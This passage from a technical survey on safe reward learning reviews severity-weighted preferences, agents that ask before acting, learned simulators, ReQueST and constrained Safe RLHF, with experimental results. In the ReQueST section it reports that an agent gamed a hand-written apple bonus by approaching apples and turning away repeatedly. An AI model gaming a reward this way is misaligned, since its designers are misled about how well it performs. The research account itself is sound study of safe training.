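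Afsharrad and colleagues compared the three treatments by training three language models on each of two sets of graded preferences. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the multiplied loss had the best average of the three in three of the six combinations of model and preference set, the moved label in two and the margin in one. The moved label came last in the other four. These results don't favour the moved label, which Kazantzidis and colleagues chose, but RewardBench doesn't test whether the differences between scores are the right size, which is what severity weights are meant to achieve.

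### Learning the sizes from graded answers

Afsharrad and colleagues call all three treatments ad hoc because none includes a model of how people assign grades. Without one, a designer has no principled way to decide whether a strong preference should count for twice or three times as much as a weak one. The criticism also applies to severity weights, since nothing in the data determines whether a collision should have a weight of 0.95 or 0.98.

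An alternative method learns the boundaries between grades. It treats the gap in reward as a position on a line, which thresholds divide into seven stretches, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The further a gap lies inside a stretch, the more likely the person is to give that grade. Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to make the observed grades as probable as possible. On 448 held-out comparisons, the resulting model predicted the exact grade in 30 per cent of cases and came within one grade in 73 per cent. A model trained on moved labels, with thresholds added afterwards, reached 13 and 48 per cent. The best version of the method also had the highest overall score in seven of twelve benchmark comparisons.

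The designer still has some influence when thresholds are learned. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model puts every training example in the right grade, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They had to add a penalty on large thresholds to keep the thresholds from growing without limit, and the designer has to choose the strength of that penalty.

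Kaufmann and colleagues' method needs less information because it uses only a ranking of the preferences by strength, for example that the preference for avoiding a crash was stronger than the preference for driving further. Under reasonable assumptions, enough such rankings determine the rewards except for their scale and starting point. A designer would still have to rank collisions above potholes and potholes above grass, but would not have to choose between weights of 0.95 and 0.98.

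They tried this on three simulated robots and a motorway-merging task, with 5,000 comparisons in each. A program made the choices and ranked their strength by the true difference in return. The reward models generally became more accurate and the agents performed better, but each setting had only five training runs, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

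## Showing people harmful behaviour without causing harm

A person has to see a collision before marking it as worse than a slow drive. An agent that learns by trial and error produces plenty of collisions, but in the real world each one causes real damage. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained one car conventionally, on their written reward function, using a version of their racing track without potholes or other cars. It spent about 50,000 steps on the grass before it drove well, equivalent to 50 entire drives of 1,000 steps each. Showing people clips of that car might have given it a better reward function, but only after the damage had happened.

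A designer can avoid causing harm by having the agent ask a person before it acts, or by producing the harmful behaviour in a simulator. Many real tasks have no simulator, so the designer may need to train one on recordings.

### Asking before acting

*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) describes an agent that pauses in unfamiliar surroundings and lets a person choose its next action. Frye and Feige tested it in gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time. In one, the agent has to cross an island to reach a goal, and stepping into the water counts as a death.

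Before each step, the program counts how often it has asked for guidance in a place with the same four neighbouring squares. If the count is f, the program asks with probability p^f, where the designer picks a p below 1. After ten questions, the probability of asking is still about 90% if p is 0.99, but only about 0.1% if p is 0.5. Each question offers two actions. The person picks one, accepts either, or rejects both, in which case the program draws a new pair. When the agent acts without asking, it sometimes records what it does, and the person later compares the recordings.

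The answers train the policy directly, without a reward model. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, but the predicted probability that the person prefers action a to action b now comes from the policy:

P = π(a) / (π(a) + π(b))

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a. If the policy gives 0.3 to stepping left and 0.1 to stepping into the water, P is 0.75. An answer of "left" raises P. Frye and Feige chose this design because an agent with only a learned reward function would keep trying dangerous actions while it searched for the highest return.

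They trained each version of the agent 1,000 times on the island and counted the deaths before it found the best route:

| Training method | Deaths | Questions before acting | Comparisons of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Comparisons only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Parenting with p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting with p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

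Most of the reduction came from learning the policy directly from comparisons. But those comparisons use recordings of what the agent has already done, so producing the examples resulted in the 47 deaths. Only asking before the agent acted brought the number of deaths below one. The "parent" was a program that always gave the right answer, so the figures are a best case for human guidance.

Frye and Feige also had a mathematical reason to avoid reward models. If two clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change which clip has the higher total, so people's choices can't determine the constant. But the constant can change what the agent does when one route is longer than another. In their example, the reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for pushing a box irreversibly into a corner. A short route that traps the box scores 0, and a longer route that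 avoids trapping it scores +1. Subtracting 1 from every step leaves all the comparisons between equally long clips unchanged, but the short route now scores −5 and the longer one −6, so the agent traps the box.

Learning one action at a time makes an agent short-sighted, because a person may not recognise a good action without seeing what it leads to. Frye and Feige therefore lengthened the recordings gradually, from one step to four. They tested this in a gridworld garden where the simulated parent's strategy watered about two dry plants per ten-step episode. After training on the longer recordings, the agent scored close to a conventionally trained agent, which watered more than five.

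### Adding reasons and questions about actions not taken

The 2022 method by Kazantzidis and colleagues builds on Parenting. When the agent offers two actions, the person gives a preference and says whether at least one would lead to a death. This second answer is the original form of the justification.

A warning also prompts the agent to propose other actions it could have taken from the same square, and the person usually only has to say whether each would have been safe. The agent can therefore learn about several dangerous moves from one visit to the water's edge, without making any of them.

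Kazantzidis and colleagues compared three versions on a modified island, with p set to 0.95 and a simulated person answering. The table gives averages over 1,000 training runs:

| | Parenting | With justifications | With justifications and questions about other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Questions before acting | 26.3 | 31.1 | 25.9 |
| Comparisons afterwards | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
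| Steps taken by the agent | 37.7 | 41.9 | 37.8 |

That is roughly 70, 40 and 20 deaths in 1,000 runs. The difference between Parenting and the full method is too large to be due to chance, although Parenting had already prevented most deaths, since Q-learning, a conventional algorithm, caused at least 20 in a single run. Justifications alone required about five more questions per run, and the questions about other actions appear to have cancelled that increase. But the published table has no separate count for those extra questions, so the saving in people's time may be smaller than it looks.

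Asking less often saved little effort. In a more relaxed setting, with p at 0.8 and fewer recordings, the full method asked 24.0 questions before acting instead of 25.9, but deaths per run rose from 0.02 to 0.13.

Eight people then used the full method to train a small mobile robot on a physical copy of the island. Training took them 5 minutes 4 seconds on average, and 3 minutes 45 seconds when they repeated it on a computer without the robot. The fastest computer run took 2 minutes 40 seconds for 27 questions, or about six seconds each. Kazantzidis and colleagues don't report how many deaths occurred in these runs, so the trial is evidence that people can answer the questions quickly, but it doesn't show whether real people's answers kept the robot safe.

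Both methods rely on conditions that hold on a board of squares but not on a road. The robot can wait on its square until someone answers, but a car can't stop halfway round a bend. The program can count visits to a square, but no two camera images of a road are identical, so it would need some other measure of familiarity. Kazantzidis and colleagues consider constant supervision too burdensome to be practical for complex tasks, because the agent has to find the right moment to ask and interrupt the task each time.

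### Driving inside a learned simulator

Frye and Feige suggest that in more complicated settings, the agent could show the person a video forecast of each proposed action. This requires a model that predicts each action's consequences. Such a model can also generate harmful behaviour that has never happened, so the designer doesn't have to wait until the agent is in danger. Kazantzidis and colleagues (2026) used a world model, a simulator learned from recordings of past behaviour, to generate such behaviour.

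The recordings contain images and actions but no rewards. For the basic track, Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 600 keyboard-controlled drives, mostly safe but with some deliberate mistakes. The original racing game represented the real world, and the agent was trained without access to the game's inner workings.

An encoder then learns from the recordings to compress each image from 21,168 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, to 32, and a decoder learns to rebuild the image from those 32. A separate network, also trained on the recordings, predicts the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action, and a memory of what came before. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a continuous simulated drive. Training the whole world model took about 10 hours on one graphics processor for the basic track and 42 hours for the track with potholes and other cars.

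Next, a person drives inside the world model. The decoder turns each prediction into a picture on the screen, the person presses an arrow key, and the network predicts the result. The driver tries varied situations and leaves the road on purpose, which harms nothing. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each were enough for the basic track, and the obstacle track took 60 drives.

A program cuts these drives into short clips and pairs them at random. People compare the clips and give their reasons, which set the weighted labels for the reward model. The best version for the basic track used 500 answers, which took about eight seconds each, or 66 minutes in total.

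The agent then drives on the actual track without further training, using model predictive control. The controller generates 15 short sequences of actions, for example turning left for ten steps and then going straight for five. The world model predicts the outcome of each, and the reward model adds up the predicted rewards. The car carries out the first four actions of the best sequence before the controller plans again. Because all the sequences have the same length, the arbitrary constant that Frye and Feige warned about affects them equally and doesn't change which one is chosen.

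Kazantzidis and colleagues report zero unsafe steps during training, since the agent trains only inside the world model. This count excludes the deliberate mistakes in the recordings. It also excludes the test drives on the actual track, where they compared models trained on different numbers of answers and identified the best. With a real car, a poor model could cause damage in these drives.

### Searching for informative clips

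The central idea of ReQueST, an earlier method, is to construct hypothetical behaviour from scratch so that it is as informative as possible (DeepMind, 2019). No human drives in the simulator, which can learn from random behaviour or safe expert demonstrations. The ReQueST paper, presented at a conference in 2020, tested the method on a simple navigation task and a two-dimensional racing game, with a program supplying the feedback.

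In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the approach with real people and a more complex world. Their agent sees a three-dimensional arena from its own viewpoint and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

Rahtz and colleagues began with clips of random actions in the learned simulator and trained a first reward model on a person's ratings of them. A program then searched for action sequences with very high or very low predicted reward by calculating how a small change to each action would affect the prediction and adjusting the actions accordingly. If a clip with a high predicted reward shows useless behaviour, the person's rating corrects the error. The designer can repeat this cycle until the reward model seems good enough; Rahtz and colleagues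 used two rounds.

The recordings took 20 contractors 160 hours in total, and the ratings took another 10 hours. The raters drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, instead of comparing clips. They were told to draw the lowest possible value as soon as the agent came close to the edge, even if it was also close to an apple.

Training the ReQueST agent this way involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than conventional reinforcement learning, and all of its falls were mistakes by contractors making the recordings. Even in the best case, the conventional agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. Its penalty for falling was 1 point, the same size as the reward for an apple. When Rahtz and colleagues tried penalties of 5 and 10 points, it failed to learn the task. However, the ReQueST agent was less capable, eating two apples on average while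 the conventional agent ate all three.

Some of the remaining failures came from the simulator, in which apples flickered in and out of view and long scenes degraded into patches of colour. Another came from a hand-written bonus of 100 points for eating an apple. The program counted an apple as eaten when a high predicted reward was followed by a sudden drop, so the agent could also trigger the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away. It sometimes did this repeatedly. Planning was also slow. An episode of about 15 seconds took 15 minutes to run on 50 machines.

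Rahtz and colleagues had hoped to test agents entirely in the simulator before deployment, but it wasn't accurate enough. They instead chose the reward model's settings by how well the agent performed in the actual arena, which they acknowledge isn't an option in the real world. A learned simulator can therefore safely provide examples of harmful behaviour before it is accurate enough to show that the finished agent is safe.

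### Human driving compared with computed search

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested whether a human driver produces better clips than ReQueST's search, using the basic track and the same world model for both. In each case a person labelled single moments as good, unsafe or neutral, so neither version benefited from comparisons or justifications.

The search took 3 minutes and 14 seconds of computing for each 50-step clip. The ReQueST model selected for this comparison used 75 clips, which took about four hours, and another that performed well used 45, which took almost two and a half. The person's ten drives took five minutes altogether. A faster computer would narrow the difference, but the search also takes more computing when clips are longer or there are more controls to adjust. A human driver needs suitable equipment, such as a hand-tracking device for guiding a simulated robot arm.

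The driver's clips were also more varied, with an average diversity score of 25.64 against 14.38 for the search's clips. This score measures how much the states within a clip differ from each other, not how much the clips differ. A two-dimensional map of all the states allows a comparison between clips. The driver's clips spread across the whole map, while the search's clips formed tighter clusters but reached a few regions the driver had missed.

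The evidence that this variety improved the driving is weak. The agent that learned from the driver's clips had a higher average return, but with ten test drives for each method, the p-value was 0.06. That test was one-sided, and a test for a difference in either direction would give a p-value about twice as high. The share of steps on the grass did not differ (p = 1.0). The main argument for using a human driver is therefore that it saves time. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that a designer with enough computing power could start with human drives and add a few rounds of search to cover what the driver missed.

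### How many recordings are enough

The five minutes of driving don't include the recordings used to train the world model, which both methods need. If the original 600 drives took about 30 seconds each, like the simulated ones, they add up to about five hours. Kazantzidis and colleagues stopped at 600 because further recordings didn't make the model's predictions noticeably more accurate.

They then built world models from only 25 and 10 drives, and repeated the simulated driving and labelling for each. With 25 drives, the world model could barely reproduce a bend, but the car still drove surprisingly well. An agent that learned from justified preferences lost little return and rarely left the road, while one that learned from plain preferences lost more return and left the road more often. With 10 drives, the controller could no longer plan, and the car managed only the simplest driving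 with either kind of preference.

A reward model that strongly favours staying on the road may thus compensate for a crude simulator, at least on a track with one kind of harm. In similar trials on the obstacle track, the agent usually needed more recordings. Rahtz and colleagues likewise found that performance in their arena declined gradually, not suddenly, with less data. Extra ratings stopped helping sooner than extra recordings did, since the agent improved no further after about 250 of the 700 curves.

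Both studies give little evidence of what it would take to build a simulator of real streets. V-JEPA 2, a large world model that Kazantzidis and colleagues mention for comparison, was trained on more than a million hours of video and then needed further training on recordings of robots. Rahtz and colleagues could divide the recording among 20 people because anyone can walk around an arena. But few people can safely fly a helicopter through aerobatic manoeuvres, and a simulator trained on ordinary flying would not learn how the helicopter behaves in them.

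### Harms that are too serious to record

A world model can predict the effect of hitting a pothole only if it has learned from something similar. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore say the recordings should include past failures or controlled unsafe behaviour, such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. For catastrophes that nobody can stage, such as driving off a cliff, they treat being close to the cliff as the unsafe state.

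Rahtz and colleagues tested whether examples of approaching the edge are enough to teach an agent not to fall. They removed every recording in which a contractor fell off the edge, trained a new simulator on the rest, and collected new ratings of its clips. The resulting agent was not significantly less safe than the original. The raters had marked any approach to the edge as bad, so the agent could learn to keep away without examples of falls.

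This works because an agent has to approach an edge before it falls. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this case with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe situation can become unsafe almost instantly. Recordings of plastic cups might help if the simulator generalises from one material to the other. The robot might also avoid dropping the cup by following the successful examples, in which its grip stays closed. But following successful examples is not enough if the danger lies on the way to the goal, as in another of their arenas, where the agent had to get past blocks without touching them.

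Using near-harms as substitutes also makes it harder to grade severity. To weight a fall from a cliff more heavily than a scrape against a barrier, the designer would have to assign the fall's weight to clips in which the car only drives near the edge. The reward model would then penalise driving near the edge as heavily as falling, and the car might avoid a safe road along the cliff.

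## What the severity weights changed in driving experiments

Severity weights affect the driving only if they change which plan the controller picks. In the racing simulation, Kazantzidis and colleagues have the controller compare 15 plans of 15 steps each. Some are fixed manoeuvres, such as driving straight, turning or braking, and the rest join two manoeuvres at random. In one example that Kazantzidis and colleagues published, the 15 predicted returns included these:

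| Plan | Predicted return |
|---|---|
| One step hard right, then 14 steps straight | 0.800 |
| 15 steps straight | 0.625 |
| 15 steps straight with half as much accelerator | 0.536 |
| 7 steps straight, then 8 steps hard left | −0.095 |
| 15 steps hard left | −1.371 |
| 15 steps hard right | −1.542 |

The table's top plan had the highest return of all 15, so the car carried out that plan's first four steps, turning right for one and driving straight for three. The controller then made 15 new plans from the latest image. A 1,000-step drive takes 250 such rounds.

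The severity weights affect the driving only if they change the order in which the planner ranks its plans. A heavier penalty for grass doesn't change the choice on a straight road, where the best plan stays off the grass anyway. It can change the choice at a bend if the fastest plan cuts across the grass and a slower one doesn't. The planner also has a short horizon, so a crash on step 16 doesn't lower a plan's return unless the reward model has learned to give less reward for heading towards a crash.

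### Equal weights as the control

Kazantzidis and colleagues first tested the weights on the basic track, where driving on the grass or kerb is the only harm. They compared three ways of collecting 500 answers. With plain preferences, the person picked the better clip or skipped the pair. With ties, the person could also answer "equally good". With justifications, the labels used a severity weight of 1 and a default weight of 0.75.

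In all three versions, the person was supposed to prefer a car that stayed on the road to one that ran onto the grass, so every reward model had evidence that driving on grass is bad. Justifications added explicit questions about safety, which might make people look more carefully, and also changed the label values.

Setting both weights to 1 separates these two effects. The labels are then 1, 0 and 0.5, the same as for plain preferences with ties, but the person has still answered the safety questions. A model trained with both weights at 1 can therefore be the control. If it drives differently from a model with weights of 1 and 0.75, the weights are the likely cause.

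Each car made ten test drives of 1,000 steps on random tracks. The control had an average return of 2,423 and spent 6.3 per cent of its steps on the grass, or 63 steps per drive. With the default weight at 0.75, the car had an average return of 2,097 and spent 0.0 per cent of its steps on the grass. Since a new patch of track scored +10 and a step on the grass scored −1, the control must have reached about 249 patches per drive and the safer car about 210.

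Kazantzidis and colleagues saw the safer car slow down for bends, where cars trained on plain preferences often kept going and ran briefly onto the grass or spun out. They suggest using plain preferences for a car race and justifications for a city centre. The car that drove on the grass scores higher under the written reward function. For the two cars to score the same, the penalty for a step on the grass would have to be about 6 points instead of 1.

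Justifications took little extra time. One person averaged 7.9 seconds per answer with justifications, 7.1 with plain preferences and 7.4 with preferences that allowed ties, so 500 answers took 66 minutes instead of 59 or 62. A second person averaged 8.1 seconds with justifications, 6.4 with plain preferences and 7.5 with ties. For both people, giving a reason added about half a second to an answer that already allowed ties. But the share of steps on the grass fell clearly below that of the plain versions only after about 300 answers, or 40 minutes.

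Kazantzidis and colleagues also trained a car on 2,205 labels for single moments, which took about as long to collect as 500 comparisons. After the first 20 minutes of answering, cars trained on comparisons had much higher returns than cars trained on labels for the same amount of human time. But plain comparisons had no obvious effect on how often the car left the road, and only comparisons with justifications noticeably reduced it.

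### What the grid of weights adds

Kazantzidis and colleagues also tried 16 pairs of weights with 500 answers. Each entry in the table gives the average return and then the share of steps on the grass.

| Default weight | Severity weight 0.6 | Severity weight 0.75 | Severity weight 0.9 | Severity weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 446; 47.5% | 1,082; 21.4% | 1,272; 13.1% | 1,986; 0.2% |
| 0.75 | −235; 50.9% | 1,014; 19.2% | 1,332; 11.7% | 2,097; 0.0% |
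| 0.9 | −365; 56.7% | −173; 53.6% | 1,095; 21.7% | 2,034; 1.1% |
| 1 | −658; 76.5% | −689; 78.8% | 547; 19.2% | 2,423; 6.3% |

The right-hand column is the best evidence for the method. With a severity weight of 1 and any of the three default weights below 1, the car stayed on the road better than the control did. When ordinary advantages ranked above safety, with a default weight of 1 and a severity weight of 0.75, the car spent 79 per cent of its steps on the grass and reached only about ten new patches per drive.

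Kazantzidis and colleagues conclude that the safety gains come from the justifications, and that good driving requires a severity weight at least as large as the default weight. But meeting that condition is not enough. With weights of 0.9 for safety and 0.75 for everything else, the car spent 11.7 per cent of its steps on the grass. This was less than with equal weights of 0.75 or 0.9, as the theorem would suggest, but nearly twice as much as with equal weights of 1. The other two pairs whose severity weight was above the default but below 1 did even worse.

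The four cars with equal weights spent between 6.3 and 47.5 per cent of their steps on the grass. This range is also puzzling, because the cars should have driven alike if only the ratio between the target gaps mattered.

A likely reason is that a label below 1 sets the same target difference in return for every harm, however long it lasts. With a severity weight of 0.9, a clean clip should have a return 2.20 higher than a clip with contact with the grass, whether that contact lasts two steps or 20. No fixed penalty per step fits both. A penalty of 1.10 gives the right difference for two steps but a difference of 22 for 20 steps, while a penalty of 0.11 is right for 20 steps but gives only 0.22 for two. Training has to compromise, which can leave the penalty for brief contact too small. A label of 1 avoids the conflict because any penalty large enough for two steps is also large enough for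 20.

On this account, a designer gains most from keeping the severity weight at 1 and lowering the default weight. This is a narrower recommendation than to rank all the reasons by severity and spread their weights between 0.5 and 1.

### Ten drives by one trained car

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested whether the differences between the three kinds of answers could be due to chance. They used tests that rank the drives because the scores did not clearly follow a normal distribution. They also corrected for making several comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the cars were equally good.

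| Comparison | p-value for return | p-value for grass |
|---|---|---|
| Plain preferences and preferences with ties | 0.1775 | 0.4905 |
| Plain preferences and justified preferences | 0.1624 | 0.0036 |
| Preferences with ties and justified preferences | 0.0058 | 0.0215 |

The car trained on justified preferences left the road significantly less often than either of the other two. Its return was significantly lower than that of only one of them, the car trained on preferences with ties.

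These p-values come from comparing particular cars, however, and a designer wants to know whether the training method would work again. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning experiments, distinguishes between variation within one evaluation and variation between independent training runs. More test drives reduce uncertainty about one car, but a researcher has to train the car again to find out how much the result depends on luck in training.

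Luck can affect training results considerably. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of the same algorithm with the same settings except for the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.0016, lower than any in the table above.

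Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) make the same point about safety experiments in *CRAX*. They trained safe reinforcement learning methods on eight simulated tasks with up to 20 seeds each. The margin of error was about 90 per cent of the average score with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. It was wider when the agents learned from images, as the racing car does. For most results, they used ten seeds and tested each trained agent in 128 episodes.

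The racing car may vary less between training runs than the agents in *CRAX*, which learned by trial and error over 500 million steps. The car's reward model combines three networks and learns from a fixed set of answers, and its planner needs no training. There is also some evidence that the result repeats. When a second person answered all the questions, the resulting car averaged a return of 2,086 and didn't touch the grass in its ten drives. The three cars in the right-hand column of the grid also had a severity weight of 1 and a lower default weight, and all four trained models did better than the control.

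Ten clean drives out of ten are weak evidence of perfect driving. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a robot that succeeds in all 20 trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate has a lower bound of 83.2 per cent. The same calculation for ten clean drives gives a lower bound of 69 per cent, so the results don't rule out a car that touches the grass in three drives out of ten. They do make it unlikely that the car leaves the road as often as the control, which spent an average of 63 steps per drive on the grass.

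The answers came from the researchers who wrote the paper, not from ordinary drivers (Kazantzidis, 2025, *Data for 'Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications'*). They knew the method, and they could tell which version they were using because each kind of answer had a different interface. This probably matters more for the comparison between separately collected sets of answers than for the grid of weights, where a fixed rule turns the answers into labels.

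### Adding potholes

Kazantzidis and colleagues next added potholes to the track. Hitting one slows the car abruptly. They collected 1,000 comparisons, at 8.7 seconds each, and measured the pothole rate as the number of potholes the car hit divided by the number it passed.

With a default weight of 0.75 and weights of 1 for both grass and potholes, the car hit fewer potholes, spent less time on the grass and had a higher return than the control, which had all three weights at 1. On the basic track, safer driving had lowered the return, but here the control lost time getting stuck in potholes. The effect of safer driving on return therefore depends partly on the harm being avoided, because avoiding a pothole helps the car make progress, while slowing down for a bend to stay off the grass does not.

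Lowering the severity weight for one hazard from 1 to 0.95 made the car encounter that hazard more and the other less. When the weight for potholes was 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. When the weight for grass was 0.95, the car hit hardly any potholes but drove on the grass more, keeping a safe distance from potholes even if that meant leaving the road.

Even a small change in the weight can affect the car's route, because a label of 0.95 sets a target of 2.94 for the gap between two clips, while a label of 1 sets no limit on it. Suppose a pothole blocks most of the road, and the planner must choose between driving through it and going round it over the grass. It picks the route with the smaller penalty in the learned reward model, so a modest change in either penalty can reverse the car's choice every time it meets a similar obstacle.

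Larger reductions made the driving worse overall and lowered the return. With a weight of 0.6 for grass, the car barely took the grass into account and got lost off the road. With 0.6 for potholes, it kept getting stuck in them.

### Adding other cars

The most complex test added other cars, which followed a simple script and drove fairly slowly. The number of comparisons rose to 1,500, partly because people had to skip more pairs in which the learned simulator produced false images. At 9.1 seconds each, the answers took nearly four hours.

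The severity weights did not work as well in the driving experiments as they had earlier. With all four weights at 1, the return was slightly below 2,000. Lowering the default weight to 0.75 barely changed the return. The car hit fewer other cars, but it hit more potholes and spent more time on the grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues conclude that neither setting dominates the other. Yet only the setting with the lower default weight satisfies the theorem's condition, and they say the theorem extends straightforwardly from one harm to several.

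Their explanation is that some default preferences were also warnings about obstacles a car had not yet reached. Lowering the default weight weakens these warnings. The theorem's proof, by contrast, assumes that default preferences are about performance and unrelated to safety.

This explanation is plausible, and early warnings should be especially useful to a planner that looks only 15 steps ahead. But it doesn't account for all the results. Weaker warnings about obstacles should have led to more collisions with both other cars and potholes, but collisions with cars became rarer. People could also have given the same kind of warning in the experiment with potholes alone, where the lower default weight made the car safer on both measures.

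Chance is another possible explanation. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robots, estimates that a success rate based on ten trials has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points when the true rate is near one half. It recommends at least 100 trials per task to detect differences of less than 10 points. Collision rates combine several encounters from each drive, so they may be more precise. However, Kazantzidis and colleagues ran significance tests only for the basic track, not for the difference between the two settings on the obstacle track.

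Kazantzidis and colleagues kept the default weight at 1 in their remaining trials and lowered the weights for individual harms. The table shows how each setting changed the car's behaviour compared with setting every weight to 1.

| Default | Grass | Pothole | Car | Driving on grass | Potholes hit | Cars hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | more | more | fewer |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | more | very few | none |
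| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | almost none | more | more |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | slightly less | more | slightly more |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | almost none | slightly more | more |

In every row with a weight of 0.98, the car encountered the harm given that weight more often. The four rows are consistent with each other and with the results for potholes alone, which is stronger evidence that the weights influence the car's behavior than any single comparison would be. The car usually became safer in one respect by taking more risk in another. For example, when the weight for grass was 0.98, it avoided potholes and other cars by driving on the grass.

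### When one harm leads to another

Two rows of the table include a change that the weights don't directly explain. When only the weight for hitting cars was 0.98, the car also hit slightly more potholes, although the weight for potholes was still 1. Kazantzidis and colleagues watched the drives and found that a collision often pushed the car towards a nearby pothole, which they call the carry-over effect.

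Lowering the weight for hitting cars to 0.75 made the effect clearer. Collisions became more frequent and caused the car to leave its route. The weight for potholes also affected collisions. With a weight of 0.98, the car hit more potholes and slowed down, and other cars sometimes ran into it. This happened more often when the pothole weight was 0.75.

A good enough simulator could reduce the problem. If it predicted that a collision would push the car into a pothole within the next 15 steps, the reward model would subtract the pothole penalty from the return of the plan that led to the collision. The planner would then be even less likely to choose that plan. But predicting where a car ends up after a collision is hard, and the simulator has to learn it from the few collisions in the recordings.

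Because of carry-over, a designer can't set the weight for one harm without considering the others. A seemingly minor bump against another car deserves a larger weight if it tends to cause something worse. Kazantzidis and colleagues hope that common tasks will eventually have standard weights, which operators can adjust to local conditions before training. They also suggest that an optimisation algorithm could search for the weights, subject to limits on the harms.

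The experiments leave the intended use of graded weights largely untested. None of the settings that Kazantzidis and colleagues describe for the track with all three hazards ranks collisions above potholes, potholes above grass and grass above ordinary advantages. The settings with a weight of 0.98 all rank at least one harm below ordinary advantages, so they can show that the weights steer the car but not that a sensible ranking makes it safe. On the track with potholes alone, two settings had fully graded weights, with 0.75 for ordinary advantages, 1 for one harm and 0.95 for the other. In both, consistent with the ranking, the car almost entirely avoided the harm with the larger weight and met the other more often.

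## Learning harm as a separate cost with a limit

Severity weights put harm and progress into a single reward, so enough progress can always outweigh a harm. An alternative is to keep the usual reward and add a separate cost that counts only harm. The agent is then trained to get the highest return it can while keeping the cost under a limit.

The formal name for this is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement learning task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constraint is the added part:

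maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R is its expected return, J_C is its expected total cost and d is the limit. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

### A limit instead of a penalty

Most people would find it easier to say how many crashes per hundred trips they could accept than how many points a crash should subtract. In the earlier example, a safe arrival scores +100 and staying parked scores 0. A crash now adds nothing to the return and 1 to the cost. The designer accepts one crash in 100 trips, so the limit d is 0.01. The car currently crashes on two trips in 100, so it would break the limit if it drove every time.

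Algorithms often enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable penalty for each unit of cost. The agent maximises J_R − λ × J_C, and the algorithm keeps updating λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (J_C − d))

The algorithm automatically raises λ while the car crashes too often. In the example, λ rises to 4,900, where the average penalty of 0.02 × 4,900 equals the 98 points that an average trip earns. The formula from the audit of driving rewards gives the same crash penalty for a car that should drive only if at least 98 trips in 100 succeed.

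The example also shows two odd consequences of limiting an average. When λ is 4,900, driving and parking are equally good, and the best policy within the limit is to drive on a random half of the trips. The car then crashes once in 100 trips and averages 49 points. If it later improves and crashes only once in 200 trips, it can drive every time without reaching the limit. λ then falls to zero, and the car's only reason to avoid a crash is the 100 points it would lose by not arriving.

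### Separate answers about help and harm

People can supply the cost function by comparing answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this split for language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid workers compared pairs of answers to the same question, ranking them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The workers also marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

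The helpfulness rankings train a reward model and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model, both with the Bradley–Terry loss. Rankings alone don't show where harm begins, so Dai and colleagues use the safety labels to set the zero point. They treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of 0. Unsafe answers should have a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. If C is the predicted cost, the probability that an answer is unsafe is 1 / (1 + exp(−C)), which is 0.88 for a cost of 2.

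Human evaluators found that a small language model had become both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training. Dai and colleagues had first wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0, but they found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. This limit is weaker because safe answers have negative costs, so an answer at −3 can offset one at +3. The designer can tighten the limit by adding a constant to the average.

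*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) says that limiting expected cost is often inadequate when rare, very bad outcomes matter. It instead compares the model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises another variant, which requires high confidence that the model is safe.

### How a correct ranking can underestimate harm

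Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, applied the split between reward and cost to robots and driving. They found that a Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons can rank every trajectory correctly and still get the average cost wrong. This error matters a great deal if the limit applies to the average cost, but does little damage if the agent only has to pick the better of two plans.

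Suppose the limit on average cost is 5, and five drives have true costs of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 44. Their average is 10, twice the limit. A cost model that predicts 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 would get every comparison right, but its average is 2, so an algorithm using these predictions would treat the limit as met and leave the policy as it is.

The true costs in this example are heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large values account for much of the average. Li and colleagues expect such costs in physical tasks because one failure tends to cause others. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to hit something else, as when the racing car slid from a collision into a pothole.

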